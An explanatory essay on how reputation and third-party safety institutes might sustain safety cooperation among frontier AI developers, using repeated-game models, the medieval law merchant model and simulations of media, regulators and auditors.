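# Reputation and third-party safety institutes as a way to sustain cooperation between AI developers

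## The cooperation problem between AI developers

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer can test whether such a model would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, protect the model against theft, and hold back its release until the test results are in. This safety work costs money and, more importantly, takes time. Developers compete for customers, staff and investment, and each may fear that a rival that skips this work will get ahead.

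One proposed remedy relies on reputation, meaning what others believe about a developer from its record and how they treat it as a result. Government safety institutes, non-profit evaluators or paid auditors check whether each company keeps its promises and make the results known, so that a company that breaks its word loses business, employees, capital or political goodwill. The case for these outside checks rests on a fairly simple piece of game theory. A developer cooperates by taking the agreed or promised safety measures, and defects by skipping or weakening them to gain speed or save money. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) distinguishes this kind of cooperation from a cartel, since developers who take precautions still compete on products.

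### Why a company would skimp on safety it values

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, is the standard statement of the problem. It starts from the forces that make most products tolerably safe: customers avoid dangerous goods, courts make firms pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. All of these look weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, and the developers themselves struggle to measure the risk. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest where the potential harm is greatest. Regulators mostly lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country.

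Competition then weakens any remaining incentive to develop AI responsibly. If first place in the market is worth more than second, a company can improve its expected place by moving money and time from testing to development. This worsens its competitors' expected places, which gives them a reason to do the same. Once all of them have cut testing, the ranking is roughly unchanged and every system is riskier. Askell and colleagues therefore class responsible development as a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Their claim depends on at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and in many markets late entrants do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. They also assume, as a worst case, that companies are driven by profit alone, though they do not believe this.

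Heads of AI companies now describe their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that any leading company could in theory slow down on its own, but that rivalry, the profit motive and White House worries about China all discourage this. These statements fit the diagnosis of a cooperation problem,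 although slowing down is only one kind of safety measure and endorsing it publicly is easy.

### A single round

Take two companies, A and B, each of which must decide once whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers below are payoffs, A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A company that defects while its rival cooperates gets the highest payoff, T (here 5). Each company gets R (3) if both cooperate and P (1) if both defect. A company that cooperates while its rival defects gets the lowest payoff, S (0).

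If company B cooperates, company A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on coordination failures, proves the general version for any number of players. If each player always does better by defecting, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, then universal defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A promise made beforehand doesn't change this, because each company's payoffs stay the same.

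### Repeated rounds and the chance of detection

Developers release models several times a year, so a company that cheats will face the same rivals again, and they can punish it. Suppose both companies cooperate until a defection becomes known and then defect permanently, a rule game theorists call a grim trigger. Whether this rule sustains cooperation depends partly on two quantities. The first, δ, is the weight a company puts on the next round relative to the present one. At δ = 0.8, a payoff next round counts for four fifths of the same payoff now. The second, q, is the detection probability, which is the chance that a defection is discovered and becomes known to those who can respond.

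A company that always cooperates collects R in every round, which with discounting adds up to R/(1 − δ). A company that defects in this round collects T. From the next round on, with probability 1 − q, nobody has noticed and cooperation continues, worth R/(1 − δ). With probability q the punishment has begun, and the future is worth only P/(1 − δ). Weigh the second and third amounts by their probabilities, multiply by δ because they start a round later, and compare the total with steady cooperation. Cooperation pays at least as well when

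T − R ≤ δq(R − P)/(1 − δ).

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating. The right side is the expected loss, which is the surplus R − P that cooperation yields per round, summed over all later rounds and scaled down by the chance of getting away with it.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.8, the gain from cheating is 2 and the expected loss is 8q, so cooperation requires q to be at least 0.25. When q is 0.25, a company expects a total of 15 whether it cheats or not. When q is 0.1, cheating once brings 16.2, so a promise to cooperate is not credible. Cheating brings only 13 when q is 0.5, so the company does better by keeping its promise.

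So a checker can deter breaches without catching most of them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar figure for two countries that agree to restrain AI development, calculating that a chance of about 32 percent of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make the advance unprofitable. But at that threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds about 68 percent of the time. A chance of detection high enough to deter a calculating company therefore gives poor protection against a reckless or mistaken one.

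Dasdan proves this detection condition exactly, with machine-checked proofs, and adds that no other rule based on public information does better at sustaining permanent full cooperation, provided the other developers cannot push a defector's payoff below P. More elaborate mutual threats therefore cannot replace better detection. No one has measured δ and q for actual AI developers, so the 0.25 illustrates how the condition works and is not a target for an inspection regime.

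Now suppose T is 15. The gain from cheating is 12, while the expected loss is at most 8 even if detection is certain, so no value of q is high enough to sustain cooperation. A payoff of that size represents a decisive lead, where one round of cutting corners puts a company so far ahead that its rivals' later retaliation hardly matters to it. Only greater patience would restore cooperation in this example (δ of at least 6/7, about 0.86), and the prospect of a decisive lead tends to reduce patience as well, because such a lead could end the contest. Reputation is then a weak deterrent, since it works through future losses that the company doesn't expect to face. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that very rapid progress makes development resemble a game played once.

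The lead also depends on how late detection comes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can either keep development in step with progress on safety or race ahead of it. Each sees the other's internal models only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly switches to full speed builds a lead equal to the lag multiplied by the difference between full speed and the safe pace. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the lag is six months, the firm is three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of disaster risk, mutual restraint survives only if the lag is short enough. When the risk is low, no lag is short enough to sustain restraint. Firms hold back regardless of the lag when the risk is very high, because a firm that races also fears the disaster it might cause. This suggests stationing an evaluator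 inside the company, who would see models before release.

All this assumes that there are no false alarms while everyone is complying, but real checks make mistakes. A test may flag a harmless model, a leaked story may turn out to be wrong, or two experts may read the same vague promise differently. If punishment is permanent, a false alarm eventually ends cooperation between companies that all kept their word. If one honest round in twenty triggers a false alarm, the first comes after twenty rounds on average. Companies that foresee this value cooperation less from the start, so the threat of losing it deters them less. Deterrence also weakens as honest and dishonest conduct become harder to tell apart, and it disappears if a checker flags every company regardless of conduct.

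Economists encountered this difficulty when studying cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a self-policing cartel under uncertain demand, where prices may fall because a member has cheated or because customers are buying less. One way to limit the damage is to punish for a while and then return to cooperation. Askell and colleagues likewise see strategic value in some forgiveness, which keeps a misreading from starting a spiral of distrust. But a shorter punishment deters less, so q has to rise to compensate.

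### Whether defection really pays

The prisoner's dilemma is the pessimistic case, and some writers reject it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that racing towards artificial general intelligence is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that racing raises catastrophic risks, that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize, and that one party's racing makes the other's more likely. If that is right, defecting alone may be worth less than mutual restraint. If T in the table is changed to 2 and the other numbers stay the same, cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation, while defection remains the best reply to defection. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts.

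In a stag hunt, trust sustains cooperation, as punishment does in the prisoner's dilemma. Let p be the probability a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) from defecting, so a company should cooperate if p exceeds one half. If cooperating while the rival defects yields −5 instead of 0, the required p rises to about 0.86. Companies can therefore fail to reach an agreement that all of them would honour, only because they doubt each other.

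Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum that he would stop if he knew the others would. Taken at face value, his answer describes a stag hunt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same in public and then carry on in private, so we can't tell from his answer which game the developers are in. The game probably depends on how dangerous they think further development is. *Racing to Ruin* reaches the same result with a formal model. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does, and when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

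The 2019 paper's five factors cover both games, and each corresponds to one of the quantities above:

- High trust is a greater confidence that others will cooperate, a higher p.
- Shared upside is a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a higher R.
- Low exposure means losing less when the others fail to reciprocate, a higher S. OpenAI gives the example of the European rules on lead-free solder: a manufacturer that kept using lead could not sell in the EU, so it was no threat to those that complied.
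- Low advantage means gaining less by cheating on cooperators, a lower T. A firm that departs from the USB standard mostly ends up with a plug that fits nothing.
- Shared downside means that everyone does worse when all defect, a lower P, as when one company's accident destroys public trust in the whole industry.

Unlike the other factors, trust cannot make cooperation worthwhile on its own in the single-round prisoner's dilemma. No value of p is high enough, because a company certain that its rival will cooperate still does best by exploiting it. Trust can help only if the payoffs change or the companies expect later rounds.

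### What an outside checker can change

An outside checker can act on this situation in three separate ways, and an institution may manage one without the others.

A third-party safety institute can raise q, the probability that a breach is discovered and becomes known to somebody able to respond, by looking where customers and rivals cannot. In the first example, raising q from 0.1 to 0.25 makes a worthless promise credible. A checker that reports a breach only to the company concerned may get the fault repaired, but it does not raise q.

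A third-party institute can increase what a company loses when its defection is detected. In Dasdan's condition, the only penalty is the collapse of cooperation. If customers, investors and others also impose a one-off loss F as soon as they learn of the defection, the condition becomes T − R ≤ q[F + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)]. Detection alone could not deter a company from defecting for a decisive lead (T = 15), but adding an F of 4 is enough if detection is certain (q = 1). F must be 16 if q is one half, and 40 if q is one quarter, which is more than twice what the company could hope to earn by cheating once and getting caught. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so large penalties make up for weak detection only to a point. Few checkers can impose F themselves. Most depend on others to act on what they publish, as did the judges who kept records in medieval trade.

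A third-party checker can also reassure each company that the others are complying. This is its main use in a stag hunt, and it requires the checker to show convincingly that companies are complying, as well as to catch those that aren't. A clean report reassures a rival only if the rival believes that a bad one would also have been published. More transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that at middling levels of trust, faster news of a rival's stop can make matters worse before it makes them better, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop, so neither goes first.

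Companies will join a scheme voluntarily only if cooperation is still worth more than racing after subtracting the cost of monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* derives this condition as an upper limit on how much monitoring countries will accept. In the numerical example, cooperation is worth 2 per round more than racing. If monitoring costs each company 1 per round for as long as the agreement lasts, this advantage falls by half and the q needed for deterrence doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5.

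### Who can punish, and what they need to know

In the bare game only the rival punishes. In practice several audiences can make a company pay, and they need different information.

| Audience | What it can do | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy elsewhere or pay less | How products compare on safety, in terms a non-specialist can use, for the version on sale now |
| Staff | Leave, refuse to join, speak out | Whether managers kept their promises and listened to the safety team |
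| Investors | Sell, or ask a higher return | Whether hidden risks could lead to an accident, a lawsuit or a ban |
| Insurers | Refuse cover or raise premiums | How often failures happen and what they cost, measured the same way for every company |
| Governments | Withhold contracts, fine, regulate | Whether a company broke a definite commitment or rule, with evidence to prove it |
| Rivals | Stop cooperating themselves | Whether the others are complying at present, including on models they have not released |

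Rivals need the most recent and detailed inside information, which companies also guard most closely. Customers need the least detail, but they need it in plain language and in a form that lets them compare companies. Staff often know about a breach before outsiders do, and their main difficulty is speaking about it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what these audiences lack, though several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems for a living and may benefit from the additional assessment it recommends. It notes that some insurers already exclude AI-related harm from their policies entirely because they cannot price it. These blanket exclusions do not distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and insurers can reward careful developers only if they can identify them. Buyers face the same problem,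 because if a cautious company and a careless one can make identical claims, the careless one can do so at lower cost and will tend to gain market share. Voluntary checks carry a related risk, since the companies that submit to them bear the cost while the weakest performers stay out.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Outside checks differ in ways that matter a great deal for q, though all of them are often called "third-party testing". Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or describes the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. The most common kind tests a model, for instance on how well it writes malicious software. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to establish whether its statements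 are accurate or whether it meets a standard.

A model test provides narrow information about one version of one model under the conditions of the test. The company may alter the model the following week. It may also be running a stronger model internally that no outsider has seen, guarding its models badly against theft, or overruling its safety staff to meet a launch date. Even an excellent test has zero probability of detecting these defections. Only someone with access to the company's records, systems and employees has a chance of detecting them.

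Audits also vary in depth, and the proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. As of January 2026, the proposal described the lowest level as the best that existing audits achieved and the upper two as not yet feasible. An audit at the lowest level can catch an honest company's mistakes, but q is much smaller when the company means to deceive.

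## The medieval law merchant: a judge without the power to punish

The standard model of a checker that can publish its findings but cannot punish anyone comes from economic history. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how merchants at medieval fairs could trust strangers when no state could enforce a contract against a trader who had left town. They proposed a judge who keeps records and settles disputes but cannot make anyone pay. They call this judge the law merchant, which is also the name of the commercial code such judges supposedly applied.

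### Why strangers cheat

Merchants at the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, sometimes brought only samples and promised to deliver goods of the same quality later. A merchant could then send worse goods and never return. In the model, each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest merchants earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns T, more than 1, and the partner makes a loss.

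Two companies that face each other repeatedly can cooperate because if one defects, the other can retaliate later. Milgrom and colleagues remove that possibility with a model in which no two merchants meet twice and nobody knows how a new partner behaved in earlier trades. A merchant's conduct today therefore doesn't affect any later trade, so everybody cheats.

Honesty breaks down more because merchants don't know each other's records than because they rarely meet. Milgrom and colleagues also prove that if merchants do know these records and care enough about future trade, honesty can survive among strangers, because the next merchant to meet a cheat will punish him. But keeping everyone fully informed would be very expensive in a large community. The judge makes this unnecessary. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, considers this the paper's main result: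 merchants need only adequate information about each other, which turns out to be very little.

### How the judge works

Each round of trade has six stages.

1. Each merchant may ask the judge about the partner's record, at a cost of k. The judge reports only whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. Both merchants learn who has asked.
2. They trade, and each chooses whether to be honest or to cheat.
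3. A merchant who asked at stage 1 may now complain, at a cost of C.
4. The judge investigates and, in the basic model, always reaches the right verdict. If an honest merchant complains about a partner who cheated, the judge awards damages of J.
5. The cheat either pays or refuses. Paying costs the cheat f(J), which is at least J, because some value may disappear when, say, a merchant has to sell land to raise the money. Refusing costs nothing at the time.
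6. The judge permanently records any judgment that the cheat has not paid.

Merchants with clean records ask the judge about the other trader before every trade. They deal honestly if both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise both play "cheat", which amounts to refusing to trade, and earn nothing. A merchant who ignores a judgment therefore never makes another profitable trade. This loss of trade is the only penalty, and merchants who have never met the victim impose it.

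### When honesty pays

Whether merchants keep to these habits depends on four decisions. The last is the easiest place to start, because each decision depends on what the merchant expects to happen next.

A cheat who has lost a case can pay f(J) and go on earning 1 − k in every later round, or refuse and earn nothing from then on. With a discount factor of δ, those later earnings are worth (1 − k)δ/(1 − δ) today, so the cheat pays only if f(J) is no larger than that.

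The victim has already suffered the original loss, so complaining is worthwhile only if the award, J, is at least the cost of complaining, C.

A merchant deciding whether to cheat compares the extra profit, T − 1, with the cost of the judgment that will follow, f(J). The merchant will be honest only if f(J) is at least T − 1.

Asking the judge costs k and makes possible a trade worth 1, so k must not exceed 1. The other conditions already guarantee this.

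Together, the conditions are

max[T − 1, f(C)] ≤ f(J) ≤ (1 − k)δ/(1 − δ).

So the judgment has to fall within a range. If it is too small, cheating is profitable or victims do not bother to complain. If it is too large, a cheat would rather leave the fairs for good than pay. Victims who foresee this will not complain, so the cheat goes unpunished and keeps a clean record. When payment is voluntary, a harsher penalty can therefore deter less than a moderate one, and the value of future trade limits how large the judgment can be.

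In the most demanding case that Milgrom and colleagues give, merchants stay honest even though a single fraud would bring seven times the profit of an honest trade. The case has T = 7, k = 1/3, C = 3 and δ = 0.9, and half of any wealth is lost when it changes hands, so f(J) = 2J. Cheating brings an extra 6, so the judgment must cost the cheat at least 6. An award of 3 costs the cheat 6 and exactly covers the victim's cost of complaining. The cheat is just willing to pay because future honest trade is worth 2/3 × 9 = 6.

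The system only just works in this example, though. If T rises to 8, the judgment must be at least 7, and no cheat will pay more than 6. If δ falls to 0.8, future trade is worth only about 2.7, and the system fails for any T above about 3.7. The victim also does badly. The model's assumptions put the loss from being cheated at more than 5, and spending 3 to recover 3 does not reduce it.

### Why every step is needed

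Checking a partner's record mainly benefits other people, because a merchant who refuses to trade with known cheats deters them from cheating anyone else. Merchants would therefore prefer to save the fee and let others do the checking. The rule that only merchants who asked about a partner's record may complain to the judge prevents this, because a partner will cheat a merchant he knows has no recourse. The rule also gives the judge an income in years without disputes.

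In the model, a fraud goes unrecorded unless the victim reports it, because the judge has no other source of information. Victims therefore need a reason to complain, and damages provide one by paying them for evidence that protects other merchants.

Cheats have a reason to pay damages because payment clears their record. If the judge kept offences on record even after payment, a cheat would gain nothing by paying, and victims could not expect damages. Almendares thinks this feature is worth copying and asks in what other situations offenders should be able to clear their records, and what they should have to do.

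When the system works, nobody cheats or complains, so merchants pay only k per round. The costs of disputes deter cheating even though nobody incurs them. It is hard to tell from outside whether the judge is succeeding, because a court could have no cases either because it deters all fraud or because victims have given up on it.

### A judge who takes bribes

Milgrom and colleagues next allow the judge to be corrupt. The judge threatens to report a nonexistent judgment against a merchant with a clean record unless the merchant pays a bribe. The merchant cannot tell other merchants about the threat. The threat can still fail, because the judge earns a fee on every query and loses those fees when merchants stay away.

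In the equilibrium they construct, a merchant who has never paid a bribe refuses, skips the query and sits out the round. The judge loses a fee and gains nothing, so there is no point in making the threat. Merchants refuse because they expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand in every later round, for an amount that takes all the profit out of trading. Someone in that position has no future income to protect, and would cheat the next partner and ignore the judgment. Refusing is the better choice as long as

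T − k ≤ (1 − k)δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the most a merchant could make from one last fraud after paying a tiny bribe, and the right side is the value of honest trade from the next round on. This condition is stricter than the one for honesty under an honest judge. In the example above, the left side is about 6.7 and the right side is 6, so the same merchants would give in to a small demand and then cheat. They would refuse if δ were at least 10/11, or about 0.91.

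Collusion is harder to prevent than extortion. A merchant with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it, cheat a new partner, ignore the new judgment and share the proceeds with the judge. Both gain from the bribe, so neither has a reason to refuse. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the hardest kind of corruption to deter, and they don't solve it. It is also the kind most like an auditor taking fees from the company it audits, although the judge at least earns a living from merchants who want accurate answers about someone else.

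### What happened in Champagne

Historians have criticized the paper's account of the fairs. The most detailed criticism is *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011), which found no private judges at the fairs. The fair-wardens who heard merchants' disputes were officials of the counts of Champagne, and by the 1260s they could seize goods and fine or jail people. Merchants could also turn to the counts' ordinary courts, to town courts or to church courts.

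The wardens could sometimes reach a debtor even after he had left Champagne. After about 1260 they wrote to the authorities where he was staying and asked them to enforce the debt. If those authorities failed to act, the wardens could ban all merchants under their jurisdiction from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine over a debt. When the mayor decided that the man owed nothing, the wardens threatened to ban London's merchants. But such letters often achieved little, and the Florentine authorities once replied that they were too busy.

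Edwards and Ogilvie also attribute the fairs' decline to a change in public policy, arguing that merchants came to Champagne because its rulers treated them even-handedly and left when the rulers stopped doing so. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297 its officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9.

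The legal historian Kadens had already argued in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (2004) that merchants' customs might have failed without police power behind them. Kadens adds in *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015) that local governments protected merchants' legal rights, which left them little need for a law of their own. *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis* (Dyble, 2025) traces a dispute of at least 120 years over whether medieval merchants had a universal law of their own making, and reports that archival research has found virtually no evidence of one. Some defenders still contest the history. *One More Time With Feeling*, for instance, denies that private arbitration has always depended on the state.

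Milgrom and colleagues have a better reply, which is that their model does not depend on how the Champagne fairs worked. They describe it as "a stylization, not set in a particular locality at a particular date". They prove that information alone can sustain honest trade under stated conditions, and evidence about the fair-wardens cannot refute that proof. They also acknowledge that the fairs worked differently from the model. Merchants there did not have to query a judge, because the authorities admitted only merchants in good standing and locked up those they caught cheating.

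This reply leaves the theorem intact, but it means the fairs can no longer be cited as a precedent. Anyone who wants to use the model then has to show that its conditions hold somewhere, and the economist Oliver Williamson complained in 1991 that nobody had described which products and organisations meet them (quoted in Masten and Prufer 2014). Edwards and Ogilvie still think informal reputation very probably played a part at the fairs. They suggest that before 1260 debtors mostly paid because they would otherwise have had to stay away from the best market in Europe for good. The model relies on the same penalty, but in Champagne it was backed by a court with a jail.

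### How AI developers differ from merchants

Frontier developers are few and know one another, so they rarely face the problem of dealing with strangers, and a record of every company's conduct would be easy to keep. But having so few developers also weakens the penalty of lost business, because a customer who boycotts one may have to accept a worse product, whereas a merchant at a busy fair could turn away a cheat and find another supplier. Rival developers cannot shut a cheat out by refusing to trade with it, because they compete with it for the same customers.

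AI developers also face larger stakes than medieval merchants did, and their important decisions are rarer. The fairs ran almost continuously through the year, so a merchant who lost access to them lost a steady income. An AI developer may get only one chance at a decisive lead, and no judgment it would voluntarily pay is big enough to stop it from cutting corners to take that chance.

The model also assumes that victims know at once that someone has cheated them. When a developer skips a safety test, nobody has a complaint to bring unless something goes wrong, and even then the people harmed may never connect the harm with the missing test. The detection probability q is therefore close to zero for an evaluator that waits for complaints, as the medieval judge does, so the evaluator has to check for skipped tests itself.

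Even detection may not be enough when each offence seems minor. *Cheating Pays* (Kadens 2019) describes Francis Newton, a London grocer who gave short weight for nearly a decade. In 1622 a royal court fined him £1,000, a huge sum, and made him apologise in front of his guild. By then, three lawsuits had drawn testimony from more than 100 people, and gossip about him had spread well beyond London. Yet his customers and apprentices stayed, and he was still in business in the same place when he died in 1630. Kadens argues that reputation punishes large frauds better than small ones, which victims may overlook, take for mistakes or put up with for the sake of the relationship. Newton is a single case, but he traded in a close-knit community with a strong guild and working courts, where reputation should have worked best. An AI developer that shortens a safety test or delays a report is closer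 to a grocer giving short weight than to one who fails to deliver, so reputation may punish it too weakly.

Finally, AI has no settled record that anyone must consult. The medieval judge's answers mattered because a merchant who didn't ask lost the right to complain. A business that buys access to a model without checking the developer's safety record gives up no legal claim. An evaluator's findings will therefore reach mainly the people who already care about them, unless a government, an insurer or a large buyer makes checking them a condition of doing business.

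## Simulated AI races with watchdogs and human players

Reputation can discipline AI developers only if enough customers voluntarily check their safety records and somebody keeps those records honestly. Researchers have simulated both conditions, and two of them have had real people race each other for money. The Anh Han of Teesside University co-wrote all of this work except Fudenberg and Koh's models. The simulations therefore share many assumptions, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

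### Copying what pays

Most of the simulations use evolutionary game theory, which models a population whose members each follow a simple rule, such as "always develop safely", rather than perfectly calculating what to do. The members play and compare their earnings, and rules that earn more than average spread because others copy them. In the standard version, the replicator equation, the share x of the population that follows a rule changes at the rate x(π − π̄), where π is what the rule earns and π̄ is the population's average. If 20 percent of companies cut corners and earn 3 while the average company earns 2, their share starts to grow at 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2 per unit of time.

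In simulations with a limited number of players, chance affects which rules spread. A player picks another at random and copies that player's rule with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other player earns and β measures how strongly earnings influence copying. When β is 0, the probability is 50 percent regardless of earnings. When β is 1 and the other player earns 2 more, it is 88 percent. Players also occasionally switch rules at random, which keeps rare behaviour from disappearing permanently.

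This approach suits consumers, who are numerous, often poorly informed and inclined to imitate one another. It suits frontier developers less well, because there are only a handful of them and they employ people to think ahead. The simulations are better at showing which way incentives push than at predicting what any company will do.

### Customers who pay for news

Press coverage has changed how AI companies behave. In 2024 the news site Vox exposed clauses in OpenAI's contracts that stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI then removed them. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* and ask whether coverage alone, without government regulation, could get developers to build AI safely.

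In the simulation, one user meets one company in each round. The company builds either a safe product, at an extra cost of 0.1, or an unsafe one. It earns 0.4 if the user adopts the product. The user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow a free news outlet that guesses at random. The rest pay 0.1 to follow an investigative outlet that judges companies correctly 90 percent of the time.

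Only the paying subscribers give a company any reason to be safe, because all other users treat safe and unsafe products alike. If the investigative outlet is right with probability a, a subscriber adopts a safe product with probability a and an unsafe one with probability 1 − a. It follows from the payoffs that safety is the better business when

s(2a − 1)b > c,

where s is the share of users who subscribe, b is the revenue from an adoption and c is the cost of safety. At an accuracy of 90 percent, at least 31 percent of users must subscribe. At 70 percent accuracy the figure is 63 percent, and at 60 percent even a fully subscribed public is not enough. The term 2a − 1 is the detection probability minus the rate of false alarms, so wrongly accusing safe companies does as much damage as missing unsafe ones.

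When every company is safe, users do better without a subscription. A subscriber earns 0.26, after paying the fee and missing some good products because of bad advice, while a user who adopts everything earns 0.4, so users cancel. Once too few subscribers remain, unsafe companies earn more and multiply, users get hurt, and the outlet becomes worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that the populations repeated this cycle indefinitely and never settled into full cooperation.

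The simulated players can also get stuck in a worse state, in which every company is unsafe. A user who refuses all AI products then earns nothing, while one who pays for news about the companies loses 0.18, so nobody subscribes. Without subscribers, no company has a reason to become safe. Of about 1.17 million starting mixtures of behaviour, 38.6 percent ended in this state. With slightly different costs, a run that started with half the companies safe kept cycling, while one that started with 45 percent safe ended in the all-unsafe state. In smaller simulated populations, random experimentation regularly let players escape it.

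With the other values held fixed, cooperation broke down when the news cost users more than about 0.35 or when safety cost companies more than about 0.25.

These results are directly relevant to outside evaluators, whose findings also need an audience. But the simulation assumes that unsafe products harm only the people who choose them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out harm to society at large, which is the main worry with frontier models. If users lose nothing from unsafe products, adopting everything is always better for them than subscribing, so they stop subscribing and companies lose the incentive to be safe. The simulation also doesn't model a race, because companies gain nothing from being first.

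### Watchdogs that do not watch

The investigative outlet in that simulation always does its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and treats regulators as a third population with their own interests. These regulators can be state agencies or private third-party auditors to which a government has delegated enforcement.

Users choose whether to adopt an AI product. Developers choose whether to follow the safety rules, which costs 0.5. Regulators choose whether to enforce the rules, which costs 0.5 in the low-cost case, plus another 0.5 each time they punish a developer. A developer earns 4 when a user adopts its product but loses 1.5 if a regulator that enforces the rules catches it breaking them. The regulator receives 4 in funding each time a user adopts.

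In the basic version, regulators receive funding whether or not they have checked anything. Lax regulators therefore always earn more than diligent ones, and soon only lax ones remain. Heavier fines make no difference because nobody is left to impose them. Developers then make unsafe products. Users keep adopting AI if these products are still better than nothing, and abandon it if the products hurt them.

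Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In one, the government rewards regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. This can work for a time, but once developers start following the rules, regulators have nobody to catch and stop looking, and unsafe development returns.

The other remedy is for users to adopt only if the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its funding of 4. If x is the share of users who do this and all developers are complying, enforcement pays when 4x exceeds its cost. At a cost of 0.5, regulators keep enforcing if one user in eight does this, and the fine deters developers once a third of users are adopting. At a cost of 5, enforcement doesn't pay even if every user does this. Conditional trust can then leave users worse off, because they refuse unsafe products that would still have been of some use to them. The cost of competent testing is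 therefore critical, and Alalawi and colleagues note that evaluators compete with developers for scarce experts and computing power.

The medieval judge was under similar pressure, since merchants who lost confidence in him stopped paying his fees. But the simulation assumes that users learn, for free and without error, which regulators do their work. Customers who cannot judge a developer's safety testing will probably struggle to judge an auditor's too. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments could help by having evaluators register their tests in advance, so that others can see whether they ran them.

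*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models AI companies that buy checks from private auditors, and a government that decides how to reward the auditors but cannot tell good ones from bad. The obvious scheme, a bounty for each unsafe company caught, fails because companies learn how hard each auditor looks and adjust. They behave well under a careful auditor, who then catches nobody, and cut corners under a careless one, who notices nothing. Neither auditor earns a bounty, but the careless one has lower costs, so careful auditing dies out.

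They recommend paying every auditor by default and withholding payment from any that is found to have missed unsafe conduct it should have caught. Careful auditors then keep their income even when there is nothing to find. The scheme depends on misses being discovered, which is plausible for frequent, visible failures. But an auditor who overlooks a rare and catastrophic risk may collect fees for years before anyone finds out.

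### Pledges with a penalty

Regulation can also be too strict. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) simulated developers racing to dominate a field, each choosing between slow, safe work and faster, riskier work. Punishing everyone who took risks sometimes made society worse off, because in some races the benefits of speed outweighed the danger.

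In one model of an AI race, developers could choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely. Those that didn't sign could act as they liked, while other developers or a government penalised those that signed and then broke the agreement. This combination produced socially beneficial results in every short-race scenario considered. The pledge works because breaches are penalised, which requires someone to detect them. The result therefore supports giving outside checkers a promise to check against, but it doesn't support pledges that nobody verifies.

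### How quickly rivals find out

In all these simulations, information arrives in time to act on. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers the case where it arrives too late, using a model of two firms that see each other's internal progress only after a lag. The model includes monitoring but not reputation, in that no customers or investors react to what the firms do. The only penalty for racing is that the rival races too. An outside evaluator only shortens the lag, and it never makes mistakes or has interests of its own.

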